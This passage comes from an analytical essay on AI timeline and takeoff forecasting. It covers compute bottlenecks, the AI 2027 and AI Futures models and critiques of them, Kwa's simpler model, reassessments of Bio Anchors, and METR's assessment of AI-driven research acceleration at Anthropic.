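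Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the manufacturing estimates come from cases where the ratio of workers to equipment roughly doubled, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply it many thousands of times. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Abundant researchers could choose better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop failures early, while a factory has few comparable options. Davidson thinks it implausible that the bottleneck would limit progress to less than ten times today's pace, and he thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, the bottleneck has little effect until AI research labour has grown by several orders of magnitude.

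He also argues that compute matters only because it is used to run experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. This is true of experiments on models of a fixed capability, but a sceptic can answer that the useful experiments involve models close in size to the largest existing ones, and these don't need a smaller share of the available chips over time. Davidson responds that the world's capacity to run such near-frontier experiments has shrunk over the past decade, since training runs grew faster than the supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

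That is good evidence against the strictest version of the objection. But total research compute grew enormously over the same decade, so the record can't show whether progress would continue without that growth, as a software-only explosion requires.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ directly, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared how much compute each company used per employee with the price of compute relative to wages. The same 27 company-years give opposite answers:

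| What researchers need | Estimated σ | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.58 | easy substitution |
| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero | almost no substitution |

The two versions give conflicting results because they use different prices. One uses the price of computing, which fell sharply relative to wages. Companies shifted their spending towards compute, as they would if it could replace researchers. The other uses the cost of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because the models grew so much. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as they would if researchers couldn't do without such experiments.

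The estimate for near-frontier experiments has a particularly serious data problem. Whitfill and Wu took a figure for OpenAI's 2024 split of compute between research and training, a ratio of one to three, and applied it to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, even though the estimate is supposed to be about that number. The estimate of 2.58 is based on better data but doesn't account for the possibility that larger models need larger experiments.

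Allowing for a real bottleneck, Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. This is a more demanding threshold than the three years of progress in his later estimate with Houlden. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed because researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but nobody knows whether this will work for every important idea. Ho and Whitfill propose to measure the effect of compute by randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams and comparing their progress.

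## The AI Futures Model and a simpler version of it

Models of a software explosion start at the point when AI can already do all AI research, and most of them don't forecast when that will happen. The AI Futures Project tries to forecast both the date and what follows. Its model keeps the Full Takeoff Model's feedback between effective compute and automation. It differs mainly in how it estimates the effective compute that automation needs.

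Bio Anchors, the Full Takeoff Model and GATE all based that estimate on the brain, because in 2020 there was little other evidence. By 2025 METR had measured AI's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete, across models going back to 2019, and found that the horizon had grown at a fairly steady rate. The AI Futures Project considers this trend better evidence than comparisons with the brain. A forecaster who uses it must still guess how long a horizon AI needs before it can replace programmers, and whether the growth will continue at the same pace.

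### The model behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the project published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI automates coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent about a year later. To support the date for automated coding, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that would finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. With 5% of its compute, the company could run 30 copies for each of its research engineers.

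The simpler of their two methods started with AI that succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 15 minutes. They assumed that this horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten years on METR's kind of task, while Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half would do. They also gave roughly equal odds to two growth curves, one with a constant doubling time and one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The following table works out how long each curve takes to reach each threshold, counting 2,000 working hours to a year:

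| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Time at a constant doubling time | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

The accelerating curve halved Lifland's waiting time. The model then shortened all these times further to account for AI speeding up research along the way, and both forecasters got a median of 2027. Their other method estimated when AI would match the best people on a set of AI research tasks, then added time for skills those tasks don't test, such as working in very large codebases. It gave Lifland a median of 2028 and Jurkovic a median of 2027. After allowing for factors outside the models, Lifland's overall median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028.

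The story's date did not come from these calculations. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that 2027 was already Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, and that the timelines forecast was mainly meant to explain their reasoning.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examined the model and its code and mainly criticized the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite before 2029, regardless of how long it is today or how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. A Reddit user tested this by setting the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds. The median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026.

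titotal also found that the past data could not justify this choice of curve. METR had only 11 data points. Two different accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters, fitted them almost equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030 while the other gave a horizon of a few months. The model's account of AI speeding up research fared no better. Run backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic himself thought AI assistance had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

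Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of the corrections and paid titotal a $500 bounty. But they argued that nobody could yet validate a model that included all the important factors, and that theirs was still the least bad available. A version Lifland had revised in May 2025 gave a 25% to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

Part of the dispute about infinity is over what a time horizon means. Kokotajlo takes it to be the task length beyond which a company would do better to hire a person. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length then has an infinite horizon, and any curve that leads to such an AI must reach infinity at some point. METR, however, measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether a person would do better. By that measure, even a superhuman AI could have a finite horizon if it failed more often on longer tasks. Kokotajlo's argument is a reasonable case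 for expecting some acceleration eventually, but it doesn't support the figure of 10%, which largely determined the date.

Lifland's May revision treated that figure as uncertain and accounted better for diminishing returns to research. It moved the simpler method's median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the other's from December 2028 to March 2030. He later found a coding error that had brought the median forward by about nine months. If AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the factor halfway should have been 1.87, but the code made it 3.06.

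### Three stages to superintelligence

The AI Futures Model replaced both methods in December 2025. It simulates a leading AI company from the present to superintelligence, using these milestones:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | can replace all the programmers at a company trying to build AGI, using 5% of its compute |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | can also match the company's best researcher in research judgement, which makes all its human researchers obsolete |
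| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | exceeds the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The AI Futures Project measures the gaps in the last definition in standard deviations. If the best person in a field is three standard deviations above the median, a superintelligence would have to be nine above it. The project loosely uses "AGI" for the third milestone, which requires more than matching an ordinary professional.

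The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. The model extends METR's trend, but it ties the time horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time, so the horizon grows more slowly if the supply of chips or researchers does, and faster if AI speeds up research. The default curve still accelerates, so titotal's objection still applies. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, a plain exponential delays the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. It arrives in 2030 if the horizon doubles every four months, as it seemed to be doing at the time.

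In the second stage, AI acquires what the project calls research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but the company still has limited compute to run them, so better choices become more valuable. How long this stage lasts depends on how good AI's taste already is when coding is automated and how quickly it improves. The project estimated the rate of improvement from how long AI has taken to move through the human range on other measures.

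Once AI has the best researcher's taste, the company no longer needs human researchers, and the third stage begins. Better AI chooses better experiments, which lead to better AI. As with the r condition, whether this feedback accelerates depends on how fast taste improves relative to how fast new ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs, ideas get harder to find too quickly, and each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if improved taste were the only source of progress. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. Because the inputs are so uncertain, the doublings still get faster in 38% of the new model's simulations.

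The company also keeps buying chips, so it can reach superintelligence even if better taste alone wouldn't be enough. With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's contribution to chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff than on timelines, because so few people have studied how an intelligence explosion would work.

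### Why coding automation moved three to five years later

With Lifland's median inputs, the April 2025 model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 on the accelerating curve and in September 2028 on the exponential one. The new model puts the same milestone in December 2031. The project breaks the five-year difference down roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding | 2 years |
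| New estimates, mostly of how the time horizon grows | 1 year |
| The company's compute and workforce grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |

The two-year item is largely a correction to the old model. Under the research law, the boost from a single doubling of effort fades, but the old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. The old model also assumed too much help from AI on the way to full automation, partly because of the error in the code. Lifland's May revision had already fixed some of this.

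New data account for only about 0.6 years of the five-year delay, because METR's 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than Lifland's inputs implied. Nearly all the rest came from changes to the model and its projections, which supports titotal's complaint that the original structure was weak. Revising a model can therefore shift its forecast by several years even when events roughly match its builders' expectations.

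*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, points out that when *AI 2027* came out, its authors saw 2027 as the most likely single year, but their medians were already later. Newspapers reported the subsequent change in their forecasts as a retreat from a prediction of 2027. For AI that matches top experts, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. Kokotajlo's median had been roughly 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022.

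### From time horizons to uplift and revenue

The forecasts soon moved earlier again. METR had released a new version of its measurements that showed a faster trend, and newer models stayed on that trend. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant doubling time of four months, that change alone makes the forecast about six months earlier.

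A forecaster could reasonably pick either one year or three, which is a serious problem for this method. People also disagree about whether the horizon's growth should accelerate, and the answer can change the forecast date enormously. METR will also struggle to keep measuring the horizon, because longer tasks cost more to create and to test on people. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) therefore added two other ways to estimate the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. It gives most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

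Uplift is more directly related to the milestone. To use it in the full model, a forecaster enters today's uplift and how fast it is rising. The model then calculates how quickly coding tasks are becoming automatable, and from that the level of capability at which a company would no longer need human programmers. The forecaster doesn't have to choose a time horizon, but uplift is much harder to measure.

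The other new method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI developer. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The forecaster guesses what a company's revenue would be when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers. Nobody knows what revenue corresponds to full coding automation.

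The medians for the Automated Coder, after each forecaster's own adjustments, have moved as follows:

| Forecaster | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 10th to 90th percentile in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | none | none | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

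The August figures assume that no government or company deliberately slows AI development. They were out of date within three months, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that even the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date in August, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person chose the inputs for all three methods and all three feed into the same model of how AI speeds up research. The AI Futures Project admits that its forecasters may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, except for Lifland, who checked the output of a simplified uplift model first.

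He also compared actual events with the AI 2027 story. By August, progress on the story's predictions was running at roughly 70% to 90% of the story's pace. At 75% of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. This check doesn't depend on the model's equations, but it assumes that the remaining events will happen in the same order as in the story.

### The uplift extrapolation

The simplified model has three inputs and can be solved with a pocket calculator. It assumes that uplift minus 1, the amount AI adds to an engineer's speed, grows exponentially (an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference). Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months for (uplift − 1), and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder.

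The added amount therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The next table changes one input at a time:

| Inputs | Doublings | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
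| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | 4.25 | 42 | February 2030 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 5 | 25 | September 2028 |

The date is fairly insensitive to the threshold, which is an advantage over time horizons. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the figure the full model implies, adds only four months. The doubling time matters more, and the evidence for it is poor. It comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, the uplift in excess of 1 doubled every two months. The project lengthened that to about 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo raised it to 5 months out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

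The project reasons that if employees always exaggerate to the same degree, the growth rate may still be about right. But the two surveys aren't comparable, and some of the apparent growth could come from who answered and how Anthropic averaged the answers. The 1.25 figure is the median answer from people chosen for being among the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean from the other survey.

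The full model lets the doubling time shorten as the last coding tasks become automatable, and includes AI's effect on the pace of research. Halstead thinks the trend could slow if AI's judgement and trustworthiness improve more slowly than its technical skill, because engineers would have to keep checking its work.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa, who had earlier summarized it, proposed a model with eight in a METR research note from February 2026, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He objected most to how sensitive the larger model is to one parameter, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. Changing it could move the forecast date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that nobody can estimate this parameter well because the time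 horizon itself is too poorly defined, and his model leaves it out. The AI Futures Project gave much the same reason when it added its new methods six months later.

His model consists of two equations. The first is a version of the research law:

Ṡ = [L/(1−f)]^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, L the number of human researchers, C the company's compute, and f the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, which is why L is divided by 1 − f. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute to research, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. The second equation, slightly rearranged, determines f:

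f = 1 / [1 + (E/(C·S))^v]

C·S is effective compute, and E is the amount of effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. The parameter v sets how fast automation spreads as effective compute grows. The share of tasks automated rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it.

Kwa estimated that AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026, that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year, and that compute was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At the midpoints of his ranges for f and v, automating 99% of tasks requires about two million times more effective compute. At a constant 13-fold a year, that would take 5.7 years, so this rough calculation gives a date of autumn 2031. The full simulation gives a median of 2032. In it, automation speeds up software research, but progress is slowed by ideas getting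 harder to find and by slower growth in compute and staff after 2029.

Kwa assumed that AI never automates everything, that AI work on one task can't make up for a shortage of people on another, and that the time horizon doesn't accelerate, all of which make this date later. He also left out research taste as a separate skill, so his model can't forecast takeoff to superintelligence. He combined labour and compute in a Cobb-Douglas function, which makes the date earlier because a shortage of one never puts a ceiling on progress.

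Most of the growth in research output in this model comes from compute. At the midpoints of his ranges, automating 99% of tasks puts a hundred times as many people on each remaining task but raises research output only about 2.6-fold compared with no automation. Even so, by 2035, in most of the simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level and software is at least 1,000 times as efficient. METR's note calls this clearly transformative, although the model doesn't include the wider economy.

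Kokotajlo's 2027 date is for an Automated Coder, which takes over programming, while Kwa's 2032 date is for the automation of 99% of all AI research, including the choice of experiments. Kwa's result shows that a forecast for the early 2030s doesn't depend on an accelerating time horizon or on AI with superhuman research taste. But it is only a partly independent check, because he took his inputs from other timelines models and from asking around, and based his compute projection after 2030 on the larger model's.

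Kwa also argues that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. His own model gives a later date only if automation is slow and returns diminish steeply. That is a strong conclusion from about 15 hours' work, and he can't test it against past data because AI did very little AI research before 2025. The most uncertain input is v, the rate at which improvements in AI lead to more automated work. Kwa suggests estimating it by repeating uplift studies over several years, or by giving older models the work that people now give newer ones and counting how often the older models fail.

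## The models' inputs checked against measurements

Forecasters can now check some of the numbers that go into these models. Epoch AI has measured how fast training runs have grown and algorithms have improved. By these measurements, Cotra and Davidson assumed far too little growth in effective compute. In 2026 AI companies also began to release data on how much AI speeds up their own research, but the evidence on this speedup conflicts.

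### Growth in effective compute

Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Bio Anchors for Astral Codex Ten compares the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected with Epoch AI's measurements. The numbers are yearly multiples, so 3.0 means tripling every year:

| | Cotra and Davidson's assumption | Epoch AI's measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute of the largest training run | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
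| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

The 2.8 is the assumed total divided by the assumed progress in algorithms. It is a coincidence that 3.6 appears twice.

Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude. The number of years needed to cover it is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly multiple:

| Growth rates used | Effective compute per year | Years for 12 orders of magnitude |
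|---|---|---|
| Both as assumed | 3.6 | 22 |
| Measured physical compute, assumed algorithms | 4.7 | 18 |
| Assumed physical compute, measured algorithms | 8.4 | 13 |
| Both as measured | 10.7 | 12 |

Counting from 2020, the measured rates move the date from 2042 to 2032, and the rate for algorithms does most of that by itself.

In the image-recognition study on which Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. She then chose a slower rate. Later research found that the apparent speed of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, on which researchers had already found most of the savings, while developers of the largest models work on hard ones. Cotra's adjustment was still only part of the problem, since using 1.7 unchanged would have shortened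 the 22 years only to about 18.

Both forecasters came close on spending and hardware prices, but they left out the length of training runs, which developers have been extending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train. Cotra had expected the largest run to cost $1 billion by then. The $400 million was about 6% of the roughly $7 billion that OpenAI spent on compute in 2024, so a company can still make its biggest run much larger by taking chips from other uses.

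The measured growth rate also changes the dates for Cotra's anchors. The last column below starts from 10^23 FLOP in mid-2020 and multiplies it by 10.7 every year:

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Date at Cotra's growth rates | Date at the measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 2035 | 2028 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2046 | 2031 |
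| Long horizon | 10^38 | early 2060s | 2035 |

On this trend, developers have already passed the lifetime anchor, yet the world economy still grows at about 3% a year, so the anchor's central value was too low. The 2035 date is not realistic because spending on the largest training run has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and at that pace a run that cost $1 million in 2020 would cost more than $600 billion by 2035.

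### Crox's recalculation of the Full Takeoff Model

In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into the Full Takeoff Model, and the date of full automation moved from about 2040 to about 2030. Alexander credits the whole change to Epoch AI's numbers. But Crox also added his own estimate of how much AI could already do, which had a larger effect:

| Version of the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
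| Original | 2040 |
| New growth rates only | late 2034 |
| New estimate of current automation only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

The date of about 2030 is the average of three scenarios Crox worked out in spreadsheets, which put full automation in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in 2035. In the middle scenario he assumed growth would slow after 2025, because if training budgets kept multiplying, a developer would soon need hundreds of billions of dollars.

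Crox puts the old growth rate of effective compute at 2.5-fold a year, a figure he took from the interactive version of Davidson's model, while Alexander puts it at 3.6-fold. Neither Cotra's forecast nor Davidson's had a single rate. Cotra's trends for the years after 2025 multiply to between 2.3 and 2.6, depending on how fast algorithms improve, and Davidson's rates just after wake-up multiply to about 4.5. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall if the baseline is 3.6, but little more than half if it is 2.5, because physical compute must then have been growing only 1.9-fold a year. Crox also gives a new rate of 12, compared with Alexander's 10.7, because he put the growth of physical compute at four- to fivefold.

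Crox estimated that the best AI of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could do 2.5% of AI research tasks and had used about 10^27 effective FLOP. In Davidson's central estimates, AI that can do all tasks needs six orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI that can do 1% of them. On that scale, the 2024 models were 5.3 orders of magnitude short of full automation, which would therefore take about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. This is nearly four orders of magnitude less than Davidson's estimate of 10^36.

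The choice of percentage makes little difference. By the same method, a starting point of 1% gives 10^33 FLOP and one of 10% gives about 3 × 10^31. At twelvefold growth per year, those are about a year and a half apart.

But Davidson built his scale for all cognitive work, and Crox placed the models on it by how much AI research they could do. Davidson expected AI research to be easier to automate than most work. If so, the 2024 models could do less than 2.5% of the economy's cognitive tasks, and full automation needs more compute than Crox calculated. Crox's evidence for the 2.5% was also weak. It included a METR test in which AI models matched human researchers given about four hours, at roughly a tenth of the cost, but he admitted that the figure was hard to base on data. The 2034 date, which uses only the new growth rates, has much better support than the 2030 date.

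### Was Bio Anchors nearly right?

Alexander thinks Cotra got the difficult parts right. Progress did come mostly from larger training runs, and effective compute turned out to be a workable way to measure it. But he thinks she badly misjudged one neglected number, the figure for algorithms, and that her forecast would still look good six years later if she had used the right one. Instead, the model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's typical forecast.

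Alexander thinks Hobbhahn made one of the best criticisms at the time, that the model needed ranges for its growth rates. Testing how sensitive the forecast date was to each rate could then have shown that algorithmic progress was the weak point. He also credits nostalgebraist with seeing that an elaborate model can depend on one or two poorly researched inputs, although nostalgebraist mainly had Moore's law in mind. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI before 2050, but he attributes this to existing methods working sooner than Cotra expected, because no change of method on the scale Yudkowsky described has occurred.

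According to a rejoinder to Alexander, the change of method is exactly the sort of development that Yudkowsky said a steady trend would miss. Each new GPT model used to take about a hundred times more training compute than the last, but GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much as GPT-4. Much of the improvement came from letting models reason for longer before they answer. Alexander had mentioned this change as a bend in the time-horizon trend around 2024, but considered it too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. One reader replied to the rejoinder that longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long.

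Longer reasoning is a real gap in Bio Anchors, but it doesn't discredit compute-based forecasting in general, because Davidson's model already allowed for it.

The rejoinder also argues that averaging can't correct for a guess that has nothing to do with the quantity in question. When someone multiplies five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically wrong by a factor of four or five, which is good enough for many purposes. An irrelevant guess offers no such assurance. Alexander had defended the anchors partly by arguing that the highest and lowest cancel out, but the rejoinder replies that two absurd numbers can also have a sensible average.

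The measured growth rates can't show whether the compute requirement is right, because nobody has yet trained an AGI and found out how much compute it takes. But errors in the assumed growth rates are enough to explain the late date, since the medium-horizon anchor gives 2031 with the correct rates and its original requirement. This would hold even if the requirement were wrong and the real date turned out to be 2028 or 2045.

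Alexander also tries to test the anchors with METR's time horizons. He rules out Cotra's short horizons because AI can already complete tasks that take people hours and isn't yet AGI. But Cotra's horizon describes how a model learns, while METR's measures what a trained model can do. Language models do much of their learning by predicting the next word, which has a horizon of about a second, and they can now do tasks that take people hours. If anything, this suggests that training on short horizons achieves more than Cotra assumed in 2020.

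### METR's study of Anthropic

The later models depend heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research before it can do all of that research. Until recently the evidence consisted of small experiments and surveys. In experiments with software developers that METR (2026) reported in February, tasks took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025. With tools from late 2025, developers from the original group took 18% less time and new recruits 4% less, but neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR thought the true speed-up could be much higher, because the experiment missed the developers and tasks that AI helped most.

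METR then got access to Anthropic's internal records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than before and how much of the change is due to AI. The work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's list of what it saw, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, headcount and training compute, staff surveys, and about fifteen interviews.

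METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
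| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. OpenAI's results also give reason for caution. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. This is only 17% more than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, although the two figures cover overlapping periods and may not use the same models.

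METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, and thought that other causes had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, since companies can spend money on staff and experiments as well as training compute, but it makes the 80% less certain.

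The interviews and surveys point to a much larger effect on individual workers. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice what employees reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR found such answers hard to interpret, and its developer study showed that people judge their own speed-up badly. Kwa (2026) tried to avoid self-reports by using Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. He inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it.

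A twelvefold gain in productivity is compatible with a twofold gain in progress. The AI Futures Project estimates that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, about what you get by crediting AI with 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9. If Anthropic's progress used to match Epoch AI's measurements, physical compute contributed 0.56 orders of magnitude a year and algorithms contributed 0.48. A 1.7-fold acceleration would raise the total from 1.04 to 1.77. If physical compute grows no faster than before, algorithms would have to contribute 1.21, two and a half times as much as they used to.

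In the research law, multiplying research effort by u multiplies the rate of progress by u^λ. If λ is at most 1, employees would have to be at least 2.5 times as productive to produce this acceleration. If they are 12 times as productive, λ is about 0.37. Doubling their productivity again would then speed up software progress by 29%. A low λ would be good evidence that scarce compute for experiments already limits research, but the calculation relies on the self-reports.

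METR saw no sign that data, compute or a shortage of new ideas would prevent further progress within the next twelve months. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could help other developers go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much.

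In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Cotra, who now works at METR, judged from the study that Anthropic had also crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

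### The AI Futures Project's revised forecast

The study surprised the AI Futures Project. In August, even Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the group's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. The figure was also five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. Lifland and colleagues responded within a week by forecasting that the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes a company's human researchers obsolete, will probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. They used several methods:

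| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth of employees' self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by Davidson, assuming that software progress can feed on itself | sometime in 2027 |
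| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date for two reasons. The runs that match METR's estimate usually start with AI whose research taste already equals that of a median human researcher. AI's help also grows in these runs as automation proceeds, which it doesn't in the simple extrapolations. When the forecasters added the requirement that the speed-up was only 1.2-fold in May, the dates moved later.

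Discarding the runs that don't fit is a standard way to update a model, but it works only if the equations are right. An observation to which the model gave such a low probability could mean that its inputs were unusual or that its structure is wrong. The forecasters looked for the cause and came to no strong conclusion.

The methods also rely heavily on data from one company. At the low end of METR's range, a 1.3-fold acceleration with 80% of the increase due to AI would mean that AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.24. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for this year, so that result would have surprised few people and would justify a much smaller revision.

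### How much research AI can do unaided

Most of the acceleration at Anthropic came from AI that assisted researchers, and AI working entirely alone made few contributions. OpenAI has published more on what its agents can finish by themselves. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's November report on its coding agents, estimates that their success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

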